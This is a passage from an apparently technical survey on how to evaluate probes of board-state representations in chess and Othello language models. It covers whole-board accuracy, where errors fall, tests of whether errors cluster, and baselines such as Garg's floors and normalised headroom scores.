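Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and fitted linear probes to the last layer. They report both ordinary accuracy and piece accuracy, which excludes empty squares that the probe classifies correctly. For a model trained in the standard way on 16 million human games, ordinary accuracy was 96.98% and piece accuracy was 91.82%.

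Piece accuracy keeps empty squares from hiding mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many boards are entirely correct. An accuracy of 96.98% means 1.9 wrong squares per board on average, so the lowest possible $B$ is 0% and the independence estimate is 14%. Easy squares don't inflate whole-board accuracy either. Adding a square that the probe always gets right raises the per-square average but doesn't change the number of wrong squares or $B$.

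When Balogh and Jelasity trained the model and the probe together, some probes reached an accuracy of 1.0000. A figure that rounds to 1.0000 is at least 99.995%, so even at the lower limit, 99.7% of boards are right. However, the true board was part of those models' training, so this isn't evidence about models that learn only from moves.

Other studies group predictions by piece type. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, define a board position as the full list of 64 entries but compare their probes using metrics averaged over the 13 labels.

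*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses an $F_1$ score, which combines the share of reported pieces that are really there with the share of real pieces that the probe finds. For its linear chess probe, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.98 after excluding blank squares and pieces still in their starting places, which are some of the easiest to predict. A probe with a high $F_1$ score can still make a mistake on many of the boards.

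### What to report

$B$ is computed from the same predictions as per-square accuracy, so a study should report both. It should also state whether the target includes anything beyond the squares, such as the side to move.

It is useful to include a small table showing the share of boards with no wrong squares, one, two and so on. The table shows whether errors are mostly single squares or come from a few boards with many wrong squares, as it did for Chesscog, and the two patterns call for different fixes. If most boards with errors have exactly one wrong square, the next step is to find out which squares fail. If a few boards have 30 wrong squares, the labels after forfeits are a good place to look first. The table counts all wrong squares equally, although some wrong boards allow the same legal moves as the true one.

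Reports should also give $B$ by move number. In Gated DeltaNet's full random games, 61.19% of states were exact overall, but the share fell from 86.80% between single moves 160 and 180 to 13.23% between 240 and 260. Readers couldn't infer that drop from the overall figure or from the label accuracy, which fell only from 99.80% to 98.60%. In Othello, the same breakdown would show how much of $B$ comes from early boards with few discs. With 1,000 test games and a $B$ of about 67%, the figure at each move number would be accurate to within about 3 points.

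Neighbouring positions in a game are similar, and a confidence interval for the overall score has to account for this. Walker and Lyons do so by resampling whole games. They draw 10,000 games at random, with replacement, from their 10,000 test games and recompute the score from all the positions in the games drawn. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. To compare two networks, they use the same draws for both and look at the difference in scores.

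On random games cut to human length, 97.38% of states are exact for the largest transformer, with an interval from 97.22% to 97.54%. Treating the roughly 700,000 positions as independent would make the interval four times too narrow, at 0.04 points either way instead of 0.16.

If a probe makes no mistakes on the test games, every resample is also perfect and the interval has no width. For 1,000 perfect games, a standard calculation still gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of games with an error. Resampling also can't correct for a test set drawn from an unusual part of the data. Cao and colleagues found that their loading procedure shuffled only the first 10,000 games of a sorted file. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the test games, but the new ones came from the same small part of the file, so they warn that a new seed doesn't count as a replication. Drawing the test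 games from the whole file avoids the problem.

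## Finding which squares are wrong, and when

Counting the wrong squares on each board shows whether errors are spread across many boards or concentrated in a few, but not which squares are wrong. To find those, a researcher can tag each square in every test position with facts from the game, such as whether it holds a disc and when that disc last flipped, then compute the error rate for each tag. This takes little extra work because the engine that supplies the true boards can also record every flip as it replays the moves.

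An invented example shows what the average can hide. Suppose a board has 30 empty squares, 30 settled discs that have kept their colour for a while, and 4 discs that the latest move flipped. A probe has a different accuracy on each group:

| Invented example | Squares | Accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty squares | 30 | 99.99% | 0.003 | 1% |
| Settled discs | 30 | 99.5% | 0.150 | 35% |
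| Just-flipped discs | 4 | 93% | 0.280 | 65% |
| Whole board | 64 | 99.3% | 0.433 | |

The four just-flipped discs occupy one square in 16 but account for about 65% of the errors. If errors are independent, the share of boards with every square right is $0.9999^{30} \times 0.995^{30} \times 0.93^{4} = 0.64$, so about 36% of boards contain an error. Raising accuracy on the just-flipped discs to 99.5% would increase the share of correct boards to 84%, while perfect accuracy on all 30 settled discs would increase it only to 75%.

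The breakdown also changes what the 99.3% accuracy shows, because this probe is least accurate on just-flipped discs, the squares whose owner the model has to work out afresh after each move.

### Sorting the squares

The rules of Othello suggest several ways to group the squares. The last column of the table contains expectations, not measurements.

| Grouping | Source of the tag | Expected pattern |
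|---|---|---|
| Empty or occupied | true board | few errors on empty squares, because the move list shows them directly |
| Moves since the last flip | replay | most errors on discs that the latest move flipped, because they need the newest update |
| Number of flips so far | replay | more errors on discs that have flipped often, because their history is harder to follow |
| Corner, edge or interior | position on the board | fewest ownership errors in the corners, where discs never flip |
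| Move number | length of the move list | more errors late in the game, when there are more discs with longer histories |
| Forfeits so far | replay | owners swapped across the whole board after an unmarked forfeit |

The groups overlap because late positions have more discs, more flips and more forfeits than early ones. A high error rate late in the game could come from any of these. Comparing just-flipped discs with settled discs at the same move number partly separates the effect of flips from the others.

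When most discs in a group still have the colour they were placed with, the researcher should score the discs that changed separately from those that didn't. If 95% are unchanged, a probe that always outputs the original colour scores 95% on the group but gets every changed disc wrong. Corners have a similar problem early in the game, because they are usually empty and a probe can score well on them without ever recognising a corner disc.

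The just-flipped group has the opposite problem. Unless the next player has to forfeit, a disc that the latest move flipped is "theirs" in relative labels, because it now belongs to the player who just moved. A probe that leaned towards "theirs" whenever the activations were unclear would do well on these discs and badly on discs that stayed "mine" but that a different legal move would have flipped. The fair comparison is between these two groups.

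Corner discs can't flip because no line has a square on both sides of a corner. An edge disc can flip only along its edge, while an interior disc can flip along a row, a column or either diagonal. A corner disc's relative label still switches between "mine" and "theirs" whenever the turn changes, so a probe can mislabel the disc if it gets the turn wrong.

*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) extends the corner group to all "stable" discs, which can't flip for the rest of the game. It counts corner discs, edge discs next to a stable disc, and interior discs whose eight neighbours are all stable. The edge rule, as stated, includes some discs that can still flip, because it ignores colour. For example, if Black has A1 and White has B1, Black can play C1 and flip B1. Requiring the edge disc to match the colour of its stable neighbour fixes this. The study used its labels to look for internal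 features that predict stability, so it doesn't give a board probe's error rate on stable discs.

Following individual errors through the game can also help show how the model updates disc colours. Under the rules, a flipped disc takes the mover's colour regardless of its history. A model that applies this rule directly would correct an old mistake the next time the disc flips, while one that only reverses its previous estimate of the colour would carry the mistake forward.

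### Empty squares and owners

The clearest evidence is for a difference between empty and occupied squares. In a small replication on a 6 by 6 board, a probe that only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones reached 99.99% accuracy, and one that only classified the owner of occupied squares reached 99.1%. On a half-full board, that means about 0.16 ownership errors and fewer than 0.004 emptiness errors per board, a ratio of roughly 45 to 1. The training games contained no forfeits, so the ownership score doesn't reflect the extra difficulty they cause.

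In the same replication, "theirs" was easier to recognise than "mine", probably because the disc just played and the discs it flipped are always "theirs". The just-flipped group therefore needs a comparison group.

In chess, captures remove pieces from the board, so easy squares become more common as the game goes on. Balogh and Jelasity's 24 chess models, trained on six sets of games with four objectives, show this effect. Three of the sets contain random legal games. The other three are high-quality games from Millionbase, games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and human games from Lichess.

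The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. The third and fourth are the same as the first two, but add a linear board probe and train it together with the model. Every model has 12 layers and 86 million weights.

For models trained without a probe, Balogh and Jelasity froze the weights and used 50,000 games to fit a linear probe to the last layer. They tested all the probes on 15,000 unseen games. The table gives the results for next-token training. The fourth column is calculated from the overall accuracy, and the last column gives results for the models trained together with their probes.

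| Training games | Overall accuracy | Piece accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Piece accuracy, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 10.1 | 95.5% |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% | 5.3 | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 2.9 | 100.0% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% | 6.3 | 96.8% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% | 2.3 | 100.0% |
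| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% | 1.9 | 100.0% |

An overall accuracy of 84.2% means about ten wrong squares per board on average. When ten pieces are left, a probe that predicts "empty" everywhere also scores 84%, because it gets 54 of 64 squares right, but its piece accuracy is zero.

Piece accuracy doesn't show whether mistakes fall on pieces that have just moved, pieces that have never moved or squares that a piece has just left. It leaves out only correctly classified squares, so it includes the same mistakes as overall accuracy but divides them by a smaller number of squares. Comparing the two scores suggests that roughly 25 squares per board count towards piece accuracy.

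Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes get worse at identifying pieces as the game goes on, while overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty. They describe this as a bias towards "empty". To correct it, they retrained probes with 2 to 20 times as much weight on squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one. This slightly raised accuracy on pieces and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

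That small response suggests that the main problem is probably the lack of a clear linear trace of some pieces in the last layer, rather than a bias in the probe. If the activations clearly showed the pieces and the probe were merely biased towards "empty", so much extra weight should have recovered many of them.

The joint training results show that this isn't a limit of the architecture. When a model and a linear probe are trained together on enough games, the probe can decode a nearly perfect board from the model's last layer.

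The models trained without a probe may also store more than probes later found in them. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a model may no longer keep everything it computed earlier. In Karvonen's chess models, probes could already recover the board accurately by layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model. Balogh and Jelasity also used absolute labels for both players' moves, which are harder for a linear probe to predict if the model represents pieces by owner.

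Differences in game length may also affect comparisons between rows. The random games last about 97 single moves on average and the Lichess games about 70. If the test games have similar lengths, the random-game averages include more of the late positions, where probes are less accurate. Comparing scores at the same move number would show how much of the gap between models remains after removing this effect.

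### Discs that have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues come closest to measuring errors on recent flips in Othello. They trained a separate linear probe to detect which squares the latest move flipped. At the best layer, it had an $F_1$ score of 97.1%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, that score equals the share of flipped discs the probe found, so it missed about 3%.

The board probe from the same study was wrong on only 0.4% of all squares. Suppose the latest move flips two discs and the board probe is also wrong on 3% of those. Those two discs would then account for nearly a quarter of its errors, though they make up only 3% of the board. That error rate is a guess, because Nanda and colleagues didn't score the board probe on just-flipped discs, and it could be right about a disc's owner even where the flip probe misses the flip.

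Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether the decoded board changes when a disc flips. They looked for moves that flip exactly one disc, so that the boards before and after differ only on the new disc's square and the flipped disc's square. As a control for each move, they chose another legal move by the same player in the same position that does not flip that disc.

They also required that the control move neither place nor flip a disc on the same row, column or diagonal as the disc under study. In one of their games, White can play D7 and flip C6, and the control is G1. Both versions of the game have the same history and the same next player, so any difference in the probe's output for C6 should come from the flip.

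Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these pairs, 40 at each move number from 10 to 34. They read the disc with their tensor product probe at layer 5 and subtracted the logit for "theirs" from the logit for "mine". Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The difference should be positive after the control move, when the disc is still "mine" for the next player, and negative after the flip, when it is "theirs".

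The activations clearly respond to flips. The two readings differed by an average of 13.98 logits (interval 13.86 to 14.10). If they were equally far from zero, the odds would change from about 1,100 to 1 in favour of "mine" to about 1,100 to 1 in favour of "theirs".

This average still doesn't give an error rate, because the probe makes a mistake whenever an individual reading falls on the wrong side of zero. As an invented example, suppose the control reading is always +7. If every flipped disc reads −6.98, the average gap is 13.98 and the probe makes no mistakes. If 95% of flipped discs read −7.36 and the other 5% read +0.2, the average gap is also 13.98, but the probe gets 5% wrong.

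The narrow interval limits how many pairs can have had no gap at all. With 1,000 pairs, it implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 1.9 logits. Given that spread and an average of almost 14, at most about 2% of the pairs can have had no gap. It is harder to rule out a weak response, such as the 6.8-logit gap in the invented example for the 5% of discs that the probe gets wrong.

Cao and colleagues also left out some of the cases most likely to cause trouble: positions near forfeits, positions after move 34 and moves that flip several discs. The probe had been trained on most of the games, so they present the result as a description of the activations' geometry rather than a test on new games.

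A probe that missed every one of these flips and made no other mistake would still score 98.4% on the usual average, because only one of the 64 squares holds the flipped disc. The error rate on flipped discs could be measured from the same 1,000 pairs by counting how often "theirs" gets the highest score after the flip. If the true error rate were 7%, this estimate would be accurate to about 1.6 percentage points either way.

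### Corners, edges and squares that rarely change

Baldwin plots probe accuracy for each of the 64 squares at every layer. For layer 6, he also plots the accuracy of always guessing each square's most common state. This comparison is useful for squares that rarely change, because it shows where the probe does better than that guess.

Baldwin's maps, however, pool all moves of the game. The score for a corner combines early positions, where it is nearly always empty, with late positions, where the probe has to identify the disc's owner. A probe could be poor at identifying corner discs and still have a good corner average. Baldwin also gives the values for individual squares only in plots, so readers can't calculate error rates for corners, edges and the interior from them.

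One result suggests that corners aren't always easy. A linear probe fitted only on positions with Black to move also works on positions with White to move once "mine" and "theirs" are swapped, but its accuracy is worse in the corners. This tests whether a probe transfers from one player's moves to the other's, so a probe trained on both may not have the same weakness.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, has more detailed maps of single positions, such as move 14 of one game, showing the probability that each square is "yours" at each layer. These maps help trace how a particular mistake appears or disappears from layer to layer, but estimating an error rate requires many positions. As of December 2026, no published error map appears to group Othello squares by how long ago they last flipped or how many times they have flipped.

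In chess, the squares that rarely change include those with pieces that haven't moved yet. The linear probe in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* scored almost as well with those squares left out of the score, so it could also find most of the pieces that had moved.

The same study's results can be used to check that such an exclusion works. The study reconstructed the board using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Linear probes find very little of the board at the chess model's first layer, so an autoencoder on that layer should score near zero when the easy squares are excluded, and it scored 0.01. A high score would have meant that easy squares were still contributing.

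### Late positions and forfeits

Besides the late drop in per-square accuracy in Othello, Nanda and colleagues plotted the share of boards at each move number that no probe at any of the eight layers gets entirely right. This share grows late in the game, even though a board counts as correct if the probe at just one layer gets every square right. This is the closest published measurement to whole-board accuracy by move number.

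They offer two explanations. Late in the game the model may be able to find legal moves by simpler rules that don't need an exact board, or it may struggle to compute the board correctly.

Their labels could also contribute, because they are based on odd and even moves and so don't account for forfeits. Baldwin notes that forfeits occur particularly in endgames, so some of the late errors could be correct readings scored against wrong labels.

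The overall score limits how common full swaps can be. An accuracy of 99.6% means an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board, and a full swap of 54 discs makes 54 squares wrong. Fewer than 0.5% of the test positions can therefore have such a swap. But if all of them were in the last ten moves, they would make up nearly 3% of the positions from those moves and lower the accuracy there by more than two points. Replaying the games to get the true player would show how often these swaps occur.

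Othello-GPT's own moves suggest that it usually handles forfeits correctly. In *How High Is 0.6?*, its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions right after a forfeit. The 1.33% error rate after a forfeit is low, though more than 20 times the overall rate. In these positions, the player who would normally move next has no legal move, so a legal prediction nearly always means that the model has switched to the other player.

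The 1,000 games produced only 34 illegal predictions, so the rate after forfeits is based on very few errors. That rate also measures only whether the model's moves are legal, so the decoded board could still be wrong. A probe study should report board accuracy separately for the first few positions after each forfeit.

### Testing whether errors occur together

In the invented example at the start, about 36% of boards are wrong if the probe's errors on the four just-flipped discs are independent. Only about 20% are wrong if the latest move flipped all four in one line and the probe gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. In both cases, the probe is 93% accurate on each of those discs, and its per-square average is 99.3%.

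Another reason to expect linked errors is that the probe's directions for nearby squares overlap, as Baldwin found. When he changed the activations to turn A1 from white to black, B2 also turned black in the decoded board. A similar disturbance during normal play could make both squares wrong at once.

For two squares $s$ and $t$, the strength of the link is

$$L_{st} = \frac{P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both wrong})}{P(s \text{ wrong}) \times P(t \text{ wrong})}$$

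The rate at which two squares are both wrong, divided by the product of their individual error rates, is 1 if the errors are independent. It is 14 for any two of the four discs that always fail together, because $0.07 / 0.07^2 = 14.3$. Measuring this ratio for a single pair can take a lot of data, since two independent squares that are each 99.5% accurate are both wrong on average once in 40,000 positions. Pooling similar pairs, such as discs that the same move flipped, makes the estimate more reliable.

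A shuffle test covers the whole board at once:

1. Take all test positions with the same move number, so that each game contributes only one.
2. For each square separately, redistribute its right and wrong marks at random among these positions.
3. Count the boards with no wrong squares.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the results with the real count.

Shuffling keeps each square's error rate but breaks the links between squares. If the actual number of perfect boards is higher than in almost all the shuffles, the errors cluster on the same boards. Some of this clustering may occur only because some boards have more just-flipped discs. To check, the researcher can repeat the shuffle, exchanging marks only between positions where the square has the same status, such as empty, settled or just flipped. Any clustering that remains needs another explanation.

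Published totals are sometimes enough to show that errors tend to occur together. Walker and Lyons warn that different parts of their chess state can fail together. For their largest Mamba-3 network on full random games, the board is wrong in 7.92% of states, the rule labels (side to move, castling and en passant) are wrong in 0.74%, and at least one of the two parts is wrong in 7.99%. Both are therefore wrong in 7.92 + 0.74 − 7.99 = 0.67% of states. So about 90% of the states with a wrong rule label also have a wrong board, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. For their largest transformer, the share is about 94%.

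Comparisons of this kind work only if all the scores come from the same positions. *CVChess* (2025) reports that its system for reading chess boards from images got 1,145 of 1,790 boards (64%) entirely right. If errors on different squares were independent, the system's 98.93% square accuracy on test data would give 50% of boards without a mistake, and its 99.37% on training data would give 67%. The test figure suggests that errors cluster strongly, but much of that apparent clustering could disappear if the 1,790 boards included training images.

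Owner swaps need their own test. For every position, the researcher scores the probe's board once as it stands and once after exchanging "mine" and "theirs". On a board with 54 discs, the two kinds of failure look completely different:

| Failure | Score as it stands | Score after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| All owners swapped | 10 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Three flips missed | 61 of 64 | 13 of 64 |

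Swaps in the model may be imperfect. When Baldwin reversed the model's signal for whose turn it was, later layers rebuilt the board for the other player but got some discs wrong. So it makes sense to flag any board that scores higher after the swap, even if its new score isn't perfect.

The next step is to compare the flagged boards with the forfeits. If nearly every position is swapped between one forfeit and the next, the script that makes the labels is probably alternating players without checking who moved, and replaying the games should remove the errors. If only some positions are swapped, or the swap disappears after a move or two, the error is probably in how the model represents whose turn it is.

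Govind and Arandjelović used a similar substitution to locate the errors in their image reader. When they supplied the true outlines and identities of the pieces but kept the system's own estimate of the board grid, it read every test board correctly. The grid was therefore accurate enough, and the mistakes came from detecting the pieces. Swapping the owners of the pieces isolates errors about whose turn it is in the same way. The shuffle test is worth repeating without the swapped boards, because a few boards with 50 wrong squares each could account for all the clustering.

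## Baselines: how much of the board can be guessed without tracking it

A probe's correct answers need as much scrutiny as its errors, because a much simpler method would get many of them right too. After the first move of an Othello game, for example, someone who knows only the move number can label 62 of the 64 squares (96.9%) correctly by writing down the starting position. The two mistakes are the square with the new disc, which could be any of four, and the square whose disc was flipped.

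A baseline applies this kind of guess to the whole test set. It has to predict the same labels in the same positions as the probe, or the two scores aren't comparable.

### From "always empty" to a board without flips

The table orders the main baselines for Othello by how many squares they get right with absolute labels.

| Baseline | Squares right | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
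| "Empty" everywhere | 46% | its score isn't just the share of empty squares |
| Commonest label for each square | at least 49% | it responds to the position as well as the square |
| Commonest label for each square and move number | about 62% | it uses more than how far the game has gone |
| The same, plus the last four moves | 66% | it uses more than recent moves |
| Linear probe on an untrained model | 73.3% | training added something |
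| Non-linear probe on an untrained model | 74.6% | training added something |
| The board as it would stand without flips | about 80% | the activations contain information about flips |

The untrained-model figures come from Li and colleagues, and the 49% is calculated. The other figures come from *How High Is 0.6?*. The two studies used different test positions, so the order of rows with similar figures is approximate.

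Li and colleagues give 52.95% for guessing "empty" everywhere, and a footnote gives an error rate of 47%. But about 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty in an average position, so 47% is probably the accuracy and 52.95% the error rate.

Even this weakest baseline can change how a result looks. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe fitted on 50,000 games got 99.4% of squares right at layer 5. The researchers then deleted the directions the probe used and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random and take as evidence that the model has no second copy of the board. With three labels, however, 33% is the chance level only if all three are equally common. A probe that always guessed the most common label would get about 46%. The 33% makes sense if the score weights each label equally, but if it is an ordinary per-square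 average, it is below this baseline and needs another explanation.

Guessing each square's most common label improves on guessing "empty" everywhere, because the four centre squares are never empty. Each of them has only two possible labels, so the more common one is right at least half the time, which adds at least 3 percentage points of per-square accuracy.

Knowing the move number improves the guess much more, because early boards are nearly empty and late ones nearly full. The move number is also one of the easiest facts to find in the activations, since the network's input includes each move's place in the sequence. The last four moves add information about new discs and the squares around the latest move.

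A linear probe on an untrained model, with Othello-GPT's architecture but random weights, scores 73.3% at best. A predictor would get almost exactly this score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc, which is probably close to what the probe does. Each move enters the network as its own random vector of 512 numbers. These vectors barely overlap, so a linear probe can pick out most of the played squares from a random mixture of them. Li and colleagues make the related point that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves.

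Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows how much training improved probe accuracy, but not whether the trained model tracks flips. It could also beat the untrained model's 73% by recording only who placed each disc.

The no-flip board leaves every disc in its original colour. It is right only about discs that have flipped an even number of times, including zero. In the sample game, it matches the whole board after the moves C4 and C3, because D4 has flipped twice and is white again.

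### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Pranjal Garg turns these comparisons into a general method in *How High Is 0.6?* and argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning without two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a stated set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best score reachable from the full input. The headroom is the gap between them, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

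$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

A $U$ of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor set by the simple facts, and a $U$ of 1 means it recovers everything that can be recovered from the input. $U$ is negative if the probe does worse than the floor. For numerical targets, Garg uses the share of variance explained instead of accuracy.

The headroom between the baseline and the best achievable score can vanish for two reasons. The target may hardly depend on what the model is supposed to work out, so the baseline already matches the best score, or the input may reveal too little about the target for any model to beat the baseline. In Othello, only the first can happen, because the moves always determine the board. It happens on empty squares and on corner discs, which never flip and so always belong to the player who placed them.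 Even a perfect score on these squares is no evidence that a model tracks flips.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed an earlier method with a similar aim in *Conditional probing*. It measures the information that a representation contains and a baseline lacks. The probe receives both the baseline's facts and the activations, and the result is the gain over using the facts alone. In a case study on language, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

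Conditional probing is especially useful when a probe scores below the floor. The probe might contain some information about flips but lack facts about placement that the floor includes. Its normalised score would then be negative, but a probe given both those facts and the activations could still show a gain.

### The Othello floors

Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 games of random legal moves and took eight positions from each, which gives 512,000 squares to predict. Garg used 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for choosing layers and classifier types, and 20% for the final test. All positions from one game stay in the same part, and the baselines and probes use the same split.

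The floors use three nested sets of facts about the square in question:

- **Position:** where the square is and how many moves the players have made.
- **Recency:** the position facts, plus whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** the recency facts, plus whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago.

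None of these sets involves simulating a flip. Garg fitted several classifiers to each set and kept the one that did best on games reserved for that choice, usually gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The placement floor can do slightly better than a board that ignores flips, because the classifier can learn which discs have probably changed colour since being placed.

The table gives each floor and what share of the gap between it and the ceiling of 1 each probe closes. The probes' accuracies are in brackets.

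| Facts allowed | Floor, absolute labels | Linear probe (0.745) | Non-linear probe (0.892) | Floor, relative labels | Linear probe (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Recency | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Placement | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 0.81 | 92% |

For the linear probe with relative labels (mine, theirs, empty), the calculation above the placement floor is

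$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{0.176}{0.19} = 0.93$$

The probe gets 1.4% of squares wrong, compared with about 19% for the floor, so it removes more than nine-tenths of the floor's errors. Garg's 92% is calculated from the unrounded floor.

The linear probe with absolute labels scores 0.745, which recovers a third of the headroom above the position floor but is below the placement floor. The placement floor's stronger classifier can't fully explain this shortfall, because a linear classifier given the same placement facts still scores 0.76. The early linear scores on colour labels, from 75.0% to 79.6%, are also below 80%, so knowing who placed each disc could account for them without any knowledge of flips.

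The 45% for the non-linear probe with absolute labels is probably much too low. Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original work, and describes the scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe got 98.3% of squares right. If the same floor applies to their test positions, that probe recovered just over 90% of the headroom. For relative labels, the 99.4% in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* would correspond to about 97% of the headroom.

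Garg also reports the floors' accuracy on occupied squares, which shows where the remaining errors are. With absolute labels, the position floor gets 39% of discs right and the recency floor 47%. Both are worse than guessing between black and white, because these classifiers often label a disc "empty". The placement floor gets 64% of discs right. If it also gets every empty square right, its overall accuracy should be

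$$0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.64 = 0.81$$

which matches the measured 0.80 to within rounding. All the headroom above the placement floor is therefore on the discs. With relative labels, the floor gets 65% of discs right, and the linear probe gets about 97% right if all its errors are on discs. The share of headroom recovered is the same on the discs as on the whole board, so when the floor and the probe both get every empty square right, the normalised score removes the effect of those squares.

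A high raw score doesn't guarantee a high normalised one. Garg also examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The main set of probes scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The Othello probe's 98.6% is stronger evidence because its baseline is much lower.

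### How the floor can move

The floor depends on which facts the researcher allows. Each set in Garg's method contains facts about one square and its distance from the latest move. If the classifier also knew when each player had placed every other disc, it would have the complete list of moves and, if powerful enough, could work out the board exactly. The floor would then be 1, leaving no headroom. Garg recommends choosing the facts before seeing any probe scores and reporting several nested sets, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

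Garg points out that a rule of thumb that approximates flips would also raise the baseline. For example, the rule could assign each disc to whoever last moved in line with it. If a set of such rules predicted 95% of squares correctly (an invented figure), the linear probe with relative labels would recover only 72% of the headroom instead of 92%.

Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT itself works this way. Cao and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found individual neurons for the rule that a move must enclose opposing discs. One such neuron responds to an enclosing move by flipping the discs on the model's board. Another study found that such neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. A baseline built from the same rules could come close to the probe's accuracy. But applying a complete set of correct flip rules is a way of tracking the board, so a baseline that included them would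 no longer measure how much can be guessed.

The baseline also changes during the game. If the placement facts give the right colour for 64% of discs at every stage, guessing from them gets 92% of squares right after ten moves and 70% after fifty. A probe that gets 97% right at both points closes 62% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score after ten moves, and 90% after fifty. Two studies with the same raw score could therefore provide different amounts of evidence if one used more early positions.

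Garg found a related effect with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the test data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The probe recovered 82% of the headroom, up from 78%, so its lower score was not evidence that the model's representation had got worse.

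### Starting squares in chess

The evidence from chess is older and uses untrained models as the baseline. In 2024, Karvonen reported that linear probes on untrained models got about 75% of squares right, compared with 99.1% and 99.6% on the trained models. The $F_1$ scores for each kind of piece range from 0.47 to 0.68 for the untrained models and are nearly all 0.98 or higher for the trained ones.

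The untrained scores are about 0.64 to 0.68 for kings and rooks but only 0.47 to 0.52 for knights and bishops. Kings and rooks are probably easier for a probe to guess because they often stay on their starting squares for longer, while knights and bishops tend to leave early.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found that counting pieces on their starting squares raised the score of the autoencoder on the chess model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52. The score rose because a character's place in the text shows roughly how far the game has gone. Early in the game, most pieces haven't moved, so knowing the stage of the game is enough to reconstruct much of the position.

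With starting squares left out, a linear probe on an untrained model scored 0.26, while one on the trained model still scored 0.98. Leaving them out therefore lowers the baseline a lot without hurting the probe much. The same study gives $F_1$ scores for other facts about the position:

| Fact about the position | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Castling rights | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.82 | 0.96 |
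| Legal moves | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Pieces away from their starting squares | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| A legal en passant capture | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Castling rights are easy to guess because players lose them as the game goes on and castling has its own symbol in the text. A legal en passant capture depends on the latest move and the position of a neighbouring pawn, and the probe on the untrained model failed to detect it. A high score on en passant is therefore much better evidence than a high score on castling rights for a claim about the full state of a chess game.

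### Baselines on whole boards

A study that reports whole-board accuracy should also report it for the baselines, because a guess that gets most squares right can still produce a board that never occurs. After the first move, guessing the starting position gets 96.9% of squares right but always gets the board wrong, since it lacks the new disc. Guessing "empty" for every square never gets the whole board right either.

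The placement floor does little better. At 80% accuracy, it averages about 13 wrong squares per board. Suppose it gets every empty square right and each disc right 64% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting a whole board right is then $0.64^d$, where $d$ is the number of discs:

| Moves played | Discs | Chance of a correct board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.2% |
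| 30 | 34 | about 1 in 4 million |

Averaged over a 60-move game, the baseline gets about 0.5% of whole boards right if errors are independent, and nearly nine-tenths of those boards come from the first five moves. Errors aren't independent, so the true figure could differ, but it must be very low in the middle and late game.

Garg's linear probe with relative labels would get about 41% of boards right if its errors were independent. That is about 80 times the baseline's figure, but it is weak evidence of tracking because the baseline is so easy to beat. Under the same assumption, rough flip rules that got 95% of squares right would get 3.8% of boards right, more than seven times the baseline's figure, while still making three mistakes on an average board. Whole-board accuracy also barely distinguishes the weaker baselines from one another, since they all score close to zero. A probe needs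 to beat the strongest available flip heuristic, and a large lead over a near-zero baseline is little evidence that it would.

Memorising openings is another way to beat the no-flip board. In the chess data from Walker and Lyons, a list of every training game and its positions would give the exact state, without using the rules of chess, for 17.2% of the positions in the human test games and 1.2% in the full-length random games. That covers about the first 12 positions of an average human game and the first four of a random one, counting the starting position. In Othello there are only 12 possible sequences for the first two moves, so each appears many times in a training set of 20 million games. Comparing the probe with the baselines separately at each move number keeps these early boards from inflating the result.

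### Baselines on just-flipped discs

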